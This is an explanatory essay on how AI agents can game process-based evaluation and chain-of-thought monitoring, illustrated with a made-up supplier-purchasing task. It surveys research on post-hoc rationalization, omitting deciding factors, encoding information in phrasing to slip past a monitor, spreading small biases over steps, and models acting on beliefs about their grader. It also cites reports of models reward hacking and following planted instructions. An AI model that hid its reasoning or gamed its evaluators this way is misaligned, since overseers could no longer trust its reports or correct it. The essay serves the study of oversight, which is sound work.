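# How a capable agent can game process-based evaluation of its reasoning

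## What process-based evaluation is and what it means to game it

Process-based evaluation judges an AI agent by the steps it takes and the reasoning it writes down, whereas outcome-based evaluation looks only at the final result. The agents discussed here are language models (neural networks that generate text) with access to tools such as a web browser or a purchasing system, so their text can trigger actions. Many of them write a chain of thought, which consists of working notes in ordinary language, before they answer or act. An evaluator, which may be a person, another model or a program, can read and judge these notes. An agent games the evaluation when it produces steps that the evaluator will accept while something else determines what it does.

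The running example is a small purchasing task in which an agent must recommend one of three suppliers, A, B or C. Company rules require the agent to compare them in five steps: price, delivery, quality, warranty and support. At each step the agent rates every supplier out of ten and gives a reason, and it should recommend the supplier with the highest total. A process-based evaluator scores the five steps, while an outcome-based evaluator compares the recommendation with a known best choice or waits to see how the purchase turns out.

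The two approaches can give different results for the same piece of work. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them on grade-school mathematics problems. Human annotators marked the first step in each solution that contained a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. A process reward model, a second network that scores steps, then learned to predict those labels. Models that learned from final answers and models that learned from worked solutions got the answer wrong about equally often (23.5% against 22.3%). But among solutions with a right answer, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. These percentages reflect whether human readers found the steps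 correct, and the annotators had no way to check whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

The gap is visible in the mathematics. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer *y* to a question *x*, and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a sum over the written steps *z*:

r₁(x, z₁) + r₂(x, z₁, z₂) + … + r_T(x, z₁, …, z_T)

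Each term scores only the text up to that point, not the computation inside the network that produced it. Two agents that write the same five steps for different reasons therefore earn the same score.

### Three uses of a process check

Developers can use the score as a training reward. Training then adjusts the network to make high-scoring steps more likely. Because this reinforces any text that scores well, including text that only looks right, training can go wrong even if the agent never thinks about its evaluator.

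A process check can also be used to approve actions before the agent takes them. The research organisation Ought, which favours supervising process partly because agents can game outcome measures, describes a system in which every proposed action comes with reasons, and a separate component looks for errors before they matter. Approval depends on whether the action looks good in advance, given those reasons. This kind of approval can also serve as a training signal. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an overseer estimates how useful each action will be, and the agent trains on that estimate, which must not depend on the action's actual results.

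The third use is monitoring. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a monitor as an automated system that reads an agent's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags whatever looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or investigate it. If the developer doesn't use the monitor's verdicts in training, the agent gets no direct reward for passing the monitor. But Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer who uses a monitor to find and patch flaws in training environments may still put selection pressure on the reasoning across several training runs.

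### What gaming requires

Gaming first requires a gap between what the evaluator sees and what determines the action. The size of the gap depends on what the evaluator can access. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the network's internal activations, the raw reasoning text, a summary or filtered version of that text, and the explanation given to a user. Each step away from the activations can lose information. For example, a summary may omit hedging and backtracking that would have shown how unsure the model was.

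In the supplier case, suppose the agent's files include an old email where the office manager says he likes C. Company rules forbid considering personal preferences, but the email sways the agent anyway. An evaluator who scores the five ratings against a rule sheet cannot see that influence.

The agent must also be able to predict the verdict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on beliefs about their grader, meaning a reward model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor in deployment. They took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding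 task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when taught that it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the rates are a poor guide to released products. They are good evidence that a model can act on a belief about its grader, and that in this run the tendency to do so grew with training.

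Finally, something has to lead the agent to exploit the gap. This can be training reward or an aim the agent already has. If evaluators give higher marks to comparisons that end with a confident winner, training will favour confident comparisons whether or not the ratings support one. As for existing aims, Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that treat the grader's approval as an end in itself from models that seek it to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. The two behave alike while oversight is present. Removing one source of motivation leaves the other in place. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to remove the incentive for schemes that span several steps, but they acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the approver think well of each single action. They also acknowledge that a model with an instilled "character" might pursue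 schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

### Four routes to supplier C

The agent could read the email, settle on C, and then write five ratings that support C. Deleting the comparison would not change the recommendation. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning, in which the model reaches its answer before or early in its reasoning and works backwards from it. The resulting text is usually called post-hoc rationalization.

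The agent could leave out the deciding factor. Suppose it carries out the comparison, finds A and C about level, and lets the email break the tie. Everything it writes about price and delivery is true and influenced the result, but it doesn't mention the email.

The agent could encode information in its wording. Some feature of the phrasing in an early step marks C as the favourite, and the agent picks up the mark again at the end, while a reader sees only ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues define encoded reasoning as reasoning that depends on a convention beyond the normal meaning of the words, so one test is to reword the steps without changing their meaning and see whether the answer gets worse. Farquhar and colleagues set up a similar case with loan applications. The applicant's nationality affected how the simulated loan performed, and a monitor watched the agent's notes for references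 to nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to pass the information along in a code the monitor missed. A network can also do part of its reasoning in its activations alone, without writing it down, which researchers call internalized reasoning.

The agent could instead spread the bias over steps that each look reasonable. Suppose fair ratings would total 38 for A, 33 for B and 35 for C, and the evaluator accepts any rating within one point of its own. If the agent gives C one extra point at each of the five steps, every step passes and C wins with 40. It takes four inflated ratings to put C ahead. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking in much this way, as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high reward and individually insufficient. An evaluator who added up the errors would notice that they all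 favor C, but one who only scores each step separately would miss it.

### Misleading reasoning without a strategy

A model can also write much the same text without intending to game the evaluation. Training commonly rewards a correct final answer but, as Liu and colleagues observe, does not reward the model for basing that answer on its written reasoning. A model can therefore learn to reach an answer one way and write plausible working that shows another. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, present evidence from probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, that models tuned to follow instructions often settle the answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and studied cases where the model switched to the hinted option and wrote a rationale that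 ignored the hint. Their probes could detect this motivated reasoning even where a reader could not easily identify it from the text. Either result could occur without the model intending to deceive anyone.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction most clearly in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. A model might make the same false claim to a user, that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it, for any of three reasons. It may lack accurate information and have produced a likely-sounding sentence, it may have learned in training that agreement is rewarded, or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve. The paper calls a case "strategic" only when there is evidence that the model has an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and chooses its output on that basis. By default, it classifies unfaithful chains of thought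 as "behavioral", a by-product of training that rewarded plausible explanations. It treats the two categories as ends of a continuum and places each case according to which explanation the evidence best supports.

That evidence has to come from outside the text. With the purchasing agent, an investigator could rerun the task and vary the incentive. If the agent leaves out the email only when it has been led to believe that someone is checking for personal preferences, strategy becomes a serious explanation. If it leaves the email out whoever is reading, habit is enough to explain the omission. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are similarly cautious. They don't count a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer as deception unless something further points to deliberate misrepresentation, such as reasoning that finds a required check has failed and indicates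 that the failure should stay hidden. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that some omissions are not even unfaithful, only incomplete, because detail is lost when a distributed computation is compressed into a linear narrative.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how far written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Li and colleagues define a single step as faithful if the network's activations encode the step's content and that encoding causally contributes to the output. Researchers can't simply look up the computation behind an answer, so they often measure faithfulness through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adopts a method in which a predictor sees a model's reasoning and answer on one question and must forecast its answer to a slightly altered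 one. For the purchasing agent, the alteration might be an email that praises A. If the reasoning never mentions the email, the predictor has no reason to expect the recommendation to change.

Monitorability is how well a particular evaluator can detect a particular behaviour from the evidence available. Li and colleagues require the monitor to beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before.

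Reasoning can be unfaithful and still easy to monitor. The evaluation organisation METR gives a toy example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model receives a hard problem and a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. Its account of where the numbers came from is false, but its reasoning shows the whole calculation. METR then tested real models on problems too hard for them, with clues that revealed the answer. A detector that saw the problem, the reasoning and the output, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model used the clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those in which it did not. The detector did nearly as well on clues so simple that the models often failed to acknowledge them.

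The reverse case is harder to demonstrate, because it needs evidence that the reasoning is faithful, but Li and colleagues come close. They asked an open-weight model whether pieces of code contained security flaws. Suppressing an internal direction associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some causal evidence that the stated reasoning contributed to the verdict. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Although the jury had all the information it needed, it graded the analyses exactly right only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade. In one case it accepted a coherent explanation involving a buffer overflow that human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

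A monitor's success also needs careful interpretation. In a second study by Li and colleagues, a monitor had to identify answers changed by a false appeal to authority. It classified all 22 test cases correctly, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's score.

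## Three views of what checking an agent's steps can establish

Researchers disagree about how much a developer can learn from an agent's written steps and what to do with them. Some want to train the agent on the steps. Others want to read the steps but keep them out of the reward. A third group doubts that written steps alone can show that an action was acceptable.

### Supervise the process

In a 2022 essay for Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for supervising process. They start with how people come to trust things they have never seen work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to function because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Archaeologists trust a date for the first stone tools because they can reason about the surrounding sediment, where iron-bearing minerals preserve the state of the Earth's magnetic field at the time. Both groups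 based their confidence on reasoning, without a record of results from very similar cases.

The proposal is to build AI systems that people can trust for the same reason. In an approach called factored cognition, a developer splits a long task, whose results might not arrive for years, into short tasks that each make sense on their own. In the essay's example, a person wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. The system clarifies the question and searches for papers. It checks whether each paper studied similar people, whether it reports a randomised trial or an analysis of several trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. If none pass, it relaxes the question and searches again. A person can demonstrate or grade any of these steps without waiting to see what the supplements do. Splitting up a task is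 itself a short task, so the system could learn to do that as well.

It matters that these short tasks are "independently meaningful", as Stuhlmüller and Byun put it. They contrast their approach with MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero has three networks, and one of them looks like a model of the world, since it takes a state and an action and returns the next state. But training adjusts all three together to maximise expected reward, so the internal states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Dividing a system into parts with named roles is therefore not enough, because each part must also learn its role from feedback on that role.

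In the purchasing task, this approach would replace the single agent that writes five steps with several components. One would rate prices, another would rate delivery records, and so on, and the last would add up the ratings. The last component would receive only the ratings, so the office manager's email could affect the result only by influencing an earlier component's rating. Connecting the components this way protects against post-hoc rationalization, however well or badly anyone reads the text. A single model that writes all five steps lacks this protection because the email stays in its context throughout.

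The supervisor also judges actions before seeing their results. Stuhlmüller and Byun imagine an AI adviser on business decisions. An outcome-based version trains on business returns and learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based version imitates actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly.

They see two benefits. One is that process supervision can be used for important tasks that have no usable outcome data. A developer can train a system to predict consequences thirty minutes away by running many trials, but can't do this for consequences thirty years away. Without process supervision, they argue, AI will get much better at holding people's attention and persuading them in short conversations than at long-range forecasting or policy.

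The other benefit is safety. Nobody can write down a measure of "don't cause side effects that people would object to if they understood them", so developers fall back on measurements that do not fully separate what is good from what seems good. A sufficiently capable system will take the easiest route to a high score, which could include compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. An agent trained without any outcome measure has none to game, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call safety by construction.

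That claim covers only measures of outcomes. An agent can still target the supervisor's opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge about MONA, their own scheme for approving actions in advance. The best reply on Ought's behalf is that an agent has little room to mislead anyone in a short, self-contained task. How much room it has depends on what it knows that the supervisor does not, and the essay makes a concession on this point.

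Stuhlmüller and Byun think that inner alignment failures, in which a model learns aims other than the ones its training was meant to instil, are most likely when a model can hide extensive knowledge. They mean something closer to whole branches of science that people cannot follow than to a few facts that people lack. Limiting each component's computation and memory lowers the risk but does not remove it, because even a small neural network is partly outcome-based inside. Training sets its weights to whatever makes the network as a whole work. So they claim only that process-based systems help "on the margin", and they want research on reading networks' internals to continue.

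Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that competition favours training all the parts together, because a developer can almost always do better on any single metric that way. The developer starts with a sensible division of labour, then adjusts everything to raise one overall score, and soon nobody can interpret the parts in isolation. They note that this happened in both computer vision and language processing, where structured systems now perform much worse than those trained as a whole.

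Ought's essay sketches how a process-based system might resist pressure to optimise for outcomes. One component proposes changing some weights because the change would improve results. A second component evaluates the proposal and rejects it because every part must keep a role that makes sense without reference to the overall objective. The essay acknowledges that this works only for individual systems, and only if there is a fairly sharp line between parts with a clear role and parts without one. A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum version doubted that the people maintaining the system would adopt such a rule under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. The commenter thought cost savings gave modular systems a better chance. For example, many different robot arms could share one general vision network, which would spread the expense of training it.

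On this point, the essay's worry has proved more accurate than its hope. Korbak and colleagues write that today's reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, rely heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning.

### Read the reasoning, but do not reward it

Reasoning models gave developers long stretches of ungraded written reasoning, which the 2022 essay had not discussed. Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argue that this text is valuable for safety partly because nobody graded it.

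When a user asks an ordinary chatbot to think out loud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. Training a reasoning model, by contrast, rewards the final answer, and the model's notes matter only through their contribution to that answer, much like the network's internal activations. The notes may therefore contain things that the model would lose reward for showing in its answer, including an intention to misbehave. If only the recommendation earns reward, the purchasing agent gains nothing directly by keeping "the manager likes C" out of its notes, but it does gain by leaving it out once a grader starts marking the notes.

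The group gives two reasons why such notes might be informative. They call one the *necessity* to think out loud. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. While the model produces a token (a word or part of a word), information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back in, so the text serves as working memory.

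A simplified calculation makes the limit concrete. Suppose the network has *L* layers and each layer can carry out one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. If the model writes *k* intermediate tokens, it can complete at most (*k* + 1) × *L* such steps. A problem with *n* dependent steps therefore requires

*k* ≥ *n*/*L* − 1

With 100 layers and 1,000 dependent steps, the model must write at least nine tokens before it can answer. These numbers are only illustrative, because real layers can do more than one simple operation. Some information still has to pass through the text, and training can't change that while the architecture stays the same. But nine tokens would reveal little about the model's reasoning, and the calculation doesn't imply that a person could read them.

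Korbak and colleagues describe an "externalized reasoning property" with two parts: Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and people can by default understand what the models write there. The architecture supports the first part. The second depends on training on human text before reinforcement learning, which gives models a strong tendency to use language roughly as people do. The group accepts that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings.

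Necessity matters for safety because the worst harms probably require a lot of reasoning. An agent would have to plan ahead and avoid detection to copy its weights out of a company's servers or secretly sabotage a project. Choosing among three suppliers is much easier, and a capable model may well be able to do it without notes, so clean notes from the purchasing agent are weaker evidence that nothing improper influenced it.

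In easy cases like that, a monitor depends on the other reason, models' *propensity* to think out loud even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while misbehaving, and one that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after it followed a planted instruction. Researchers don't know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference will matter more as models improve, because a model that learns of a monitor might override a habit of writing things down, but could less easily do without writing it needs as working memory.

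Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring as an addition to other safety methods and do not claim that it can show an agent to be safe. The property guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the text, so a model could write out the innocent part and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning, especially once companies routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Even an unreliable monitor that raises many false alarms is useful if it takes little effort to discard a suspicious action and have the agent try again.

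They also describe several ways in which developers could lose the benefit:

- Developers could scale up outcome-based reinforcement learning until human-written or human-judged data no longer has much influence. Nothing would then hold the notes to legible English.
- Developers could reward the notes directly, for being short, well-argued or inoffensive.
- Pressure could reach the notes indirectly. The same weights often write both the notes and the answer, so training that makes answers look good may change the notes as well.
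- New architectures could let models carry out long reasoning in continuous internal states. Such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

The second item on that list is more or less what Ought recommended, but Korbak and colleagues do not rule it out. They think training on the reasoning might make models much better aligned, although they are far from sure, and they say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might instead go back to an earlier checkpoint. They are also wary of showing the chain of thought to users. Users could report problems, but companies would then have legal and reputational reasons to train the chain of thought to look safe.

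OpenAI has adopted the cautious option as a rule. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) describes a policy against directly grading chains of thought while training reasoning models, because a model rewarded for reasoning that sounds aligned could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. One of the guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

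OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. The agent's written reasoning is therefore available to a monitor that can raise an alarm but hidden from the program that assigns reward.

This separation has proved hard to maintain. OpenAI found through an automated check that graders had seen chains of thought in some training runs for models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. Its analyses showed no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with them.

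Anthropic has had the same problem. It reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for its Claude Mythos model, and that the error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already had a separate, smaller exposure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have reworked its development process after finding the smaller exposure. These accidents are a problem for anyone who relies on ungraded reasoning, because a reader cannot tell from a model's notes whether they were graded in training. Both companies were wrong about this for a while, even with full access to their own systems.

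Keeping graders out may also help only for a limited time. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that the model predicted text better. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. As models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought, fewer tasks require them to think in text, and better control makes it easier for them to keep something out of the text. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their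 chains of thought as developers scale them up. This forecast deserves more weight because it goes against OpenAI's own interest, since the company uses monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases.

### Written steps cannot settle the matter

Grading an agent's steps and monitoring them both require an evaluator who can recognise a bad step by reading it. In *The Informed Oversight Problem* (2016), Paul Christiano asked what happens when the agent knows something relevant that the evaluator does not. This problem arises whenever one party trains another by judging its actions. Christiano also contributed to the idea of process supervision, and Ought gives him and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for any new ideas in its essay on the subject.

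His best-known illustration is plagiarism. Suppose an agent writes stories, and an evaluator rewards good ones but does not want copies. The agent, which has read far more than the evaluator, takes the plot and much of the wording from an obscure novel. The evaluator has never come across the novel and admires the result. The evaluator may be a better critic and writer than the agent, but does not know which book the agent used.

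If somebody produces the novel, the matter is settled in an afternoon. No comparable object would prove that a story is original. The difference is one of logical form. For a story *s* and a library of books *b*, the two claims are:

Copied: there is some *b* such that *s* copies *b*.

Original: for every *b*, *s* does not copy *b*.

An evaluator can prove that a story was copied by comparing it with one book, the source. Proving by the same method that it wasn't copied would mean comparing it with every book in the library, which takes ten million comparisons if there are ten million books. An agent that copied the story knows which book to check but has no reason to tell the evaluator. An honest agent would gladly prove its innocence but has no short proof to offer. In both cases, the evaluator receives a story and a statement that the work is the agent's own.

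Checking can reveal many other flaws but can't rule them out. An attacker can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but a hundred failed attacks don't prove that it has none. An investigator who finds the office manager's email has good reason to ask whether it influenced the choice of supplier C, but no list of reasonable ratings could show that there was no such email. More detailed steps don't help much, because an agent that had copied its story could also supply an outline, some rejected ideas and two rounds of revision.

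One natural response is to reward the agent for explaining its actions, so that it shares what it knows. William Saunders, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that such an agent may come to prefer actions whose explanations lose it no reward. As a made-up example, suppose supplier B is the best choice, for a reason buried in thousands of delivery records. The evaluator would value that choice at 9, but the agent loses 3 points because the explanation is long and hard for the evaluator to follow. Supplier A is worth 7, and the explanation, "it is the cheapest", loses no points. The agent recommends A because it earns 7 points instead of 6. Its explanation is true and complete, but the company gets the worse supplier.

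The same incentive can favour concealment. If admitting a flaw would reduce the agent's reward, the agent can expect more reward from a flawed action with a ready-made innocent explanation than from an equally flawed action without one. Rewarding explanations therefore affects what the agent does as well as what it writes, and an evaluator who sees only the chosen action and its explanation cannot tell which alternatives the agent passed over.

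Christiano's problem would arise even if an agent's notes recorded its thinking accurately, as long as they left something out. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and co-authors question the accuracy as well. They argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model reached its answer. One of their reasons is that a Transformer does many things in parallel, spread across its layers, whereas a chain of thought is one sequence of sentences. Several internal routes may lead to the same answer, and the text may describe one of them or none. A model can also write down a wrong intermediate step, correct it without mentioning the mistake, and still give the right answer, so that the written steps are not the ones that produced it.

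Barez and co-authors are especially worried about fields such as medicine, where a fluent rationale may give a doctor unwarranted confidence. They want developers to keep using chains of thought and researchers to test them causally, by intervening on the text or on the network's activations and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should.

This conflicts with the case for monitoring less than the titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues already accept that chains of thought are incomplete representations of a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be a useful safety layer. The doctor needs faithful reasoning, while a developer watching for sabotage needs only monitorable reasoning, like that in METR's toy example.

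The sceptics' argument is stronger against a developer who treats an absence of flags as evidence of good behaviour. Suppose the monitor reads ten thousand transcripts and flags none. That result is reassuring if the relevant kind of bad behaviour would usually leave a trace in the text, but otherwise it is very weak evidence. The developer can't tell from the transcripts which is the case, and has to find out some other way.

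### Where the views part

Four questions of fact lie behind these disagreements, and experiments can bear on all of them.

The case from necessity implies that on hard tasks the written reasoning must produce the answer, at least in part. Barez and co-authors say that nobody should assume this from reading the text. Ought's design partly avoids the issue because each component passes its output to the next, but most current agents are single models that write reasoning for their own use. To test one of these, a researcher has to change or remove the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

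Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that rewarding a model's steps would teach it to produce better ones, while OpenAI fears the model would learn to produce steps that only look better. Either could happen, depending on how well the grader can tell the two apart. The grader usually can with a grade-school sum, but it cannot with the plagiarised story, so it rewards the copyist as readily as the honest writer.

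Monitoring a model's reasoning relies on the model using words in roughly their usual sense. Models learn to do this from training on human text, but nothing in their architecture enforces it. If a model could encode its working memory in the phrasing of an innocent paragraph, it would still be thinking out loud, as the argument from necessity requires, but the text would reveal none of that reasoning to the monitor.

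**Is a plan safe when every step was approved?** Ought's argument works only if approving every step amounts to approving the whole plan. The engineers who trusted the Webb telescope understood both its modules and the plan that joined them. An evaluator who sees one step at a time may never see how the steps fit together. Like the plagiarised story, a harmful combination of steps may be obvious once someone points it out but very hard to rule out by inspecting the steps one by one.

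## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Suppose the purchasing agent recommends supplier C, and its five comparisons never mention the office manager's email. An evaluator can remove the email and run the agent again. If the recommendation switches to A, the email mattered and the notes left it out. The evaluator can also delete or alter the comparisons and ask for the recommendation again. If the agent still recommends C, the comparisons probably contributed little.

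The two methods are known as cue tests and intervention tests. A cue test detects influences on the answer that the written reasoning omits, and an intervention test detects written reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. An agent that really compares the suppliers but lets the email break a tie fails the cue test because it never mentions the email. It may well pass the intervention test, because removing the comparison could have changed its choice to B. Much of the argument over whether chains of thought are faithful comes from assuming that the result on one test determines the result on the other.

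### Planting a hint

Researchers usually run cue tests on multiple-choice questions. They ask a question, record the model's answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, since a hint that changed nothing leaves nothing to report. The score is then:

mention rate = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted option)

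Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they built biases into prompts, for example by arranging the correct answers to the worked examples in a pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases systematically shifted the models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned the biases.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

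Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions, 300 from a broad academic benchmark and 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems, and every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. The experiment produced 10,276 switches, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

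The kind of hint and the method of counting also mattered. Young also scored the cases with a two-stage procedure that immediately accepted those containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by the judge model | Acknowledged, by the two-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
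| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures in the professor's row depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. The two-stage procedure accepts any chain of thought with a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas the judge model had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might write that the professor favours B, say it will work the problem out for itself, and then argue its way to B. That would pass the two-stage procedure but fail the judge's stricter test, although an evaluator reading the text would at least know that the model had the professor's opinion available.

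DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model he reached through a commercial service may have changed since Anthropic tested it, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. A mention rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so it makes little sense to quote 25% or 70% as the faithfulness of chains of thought in general.

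Some of the switches are also noise. Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answer when its confidence was low. If the model moves at random to one of the other three options, it will land on the hinted one a third of the time, and the test will then penalize it for not reporting an influence that did not exist.

Despite these problems, the differences between hints are interesting. Under the judge model, models were most likely to report hints that involved breaking a rule and least likely to report social pressure. Young describes a similar asymmetry in Cornish and Rogers's test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, where the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds for agents, the purchasing agent would be more likely to report using a stolen price list than going along with the manager's taste, and the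 evaluator would miss the more ordinary bias.

### The thinking text and the final answer

Most reasoning models write a long thinking text and then a much shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted answer and searched both texts for words associated with the hint. The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final answers would have seen these words in about a third of the cases, compared with nearly nine tenths for someone who also read the thinking.

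GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, most often had a gap between its thinking text and its final answer. Its thinking text contained hint words in 93% of 819 cases, but its final answers never did. Qwen3.5-27B had a gap least often, in 19.6% of cases.

The evidence in *Lie to Me* doesn't fully support Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. His keyword lists include ordinary words such as "source" for the metadata hint and "evaluation" for the grader hint, so a match isn't always an admission. The prompt also asked the model only to select an option, and a short reply will leave most things out. Brevity can't fully explain the gap between the thinking text and the answer, however, because the gap depended on the hint. Models mentioned the professor in both texts in 58.8% of cases, but when the hint came from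 a stolen answer key, they mentioned it only in the thinking text in 62.7%. Young proposes that training produces this difference without any intention to deceive, since rewards that depend only on the answer could teach a model to leave suspicious-looking material out of the answer while still using it to think.

Process-based evaluation depends on which text the evaluator can access. An evaluator who scores the explanation accompanying a recommendation is reading the text in which these models were least likely to mention what had swayed them.

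Asking a model to think less may make the problem worse. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied open reasoning models prompted to skip their thinking or keep it within a token budget. Under both instructions, the models rationalized post hoc and withheld cues more often. Yang and colleagues call this behaviour "scheming", a stronger word than their evidence requires, because a model with less room to write will leave more out whatever its aims.

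### Inconsistency without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and real influences on an agent are rarely identified in advance. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, then swapped the two things and asked again in a separate conversation, so exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

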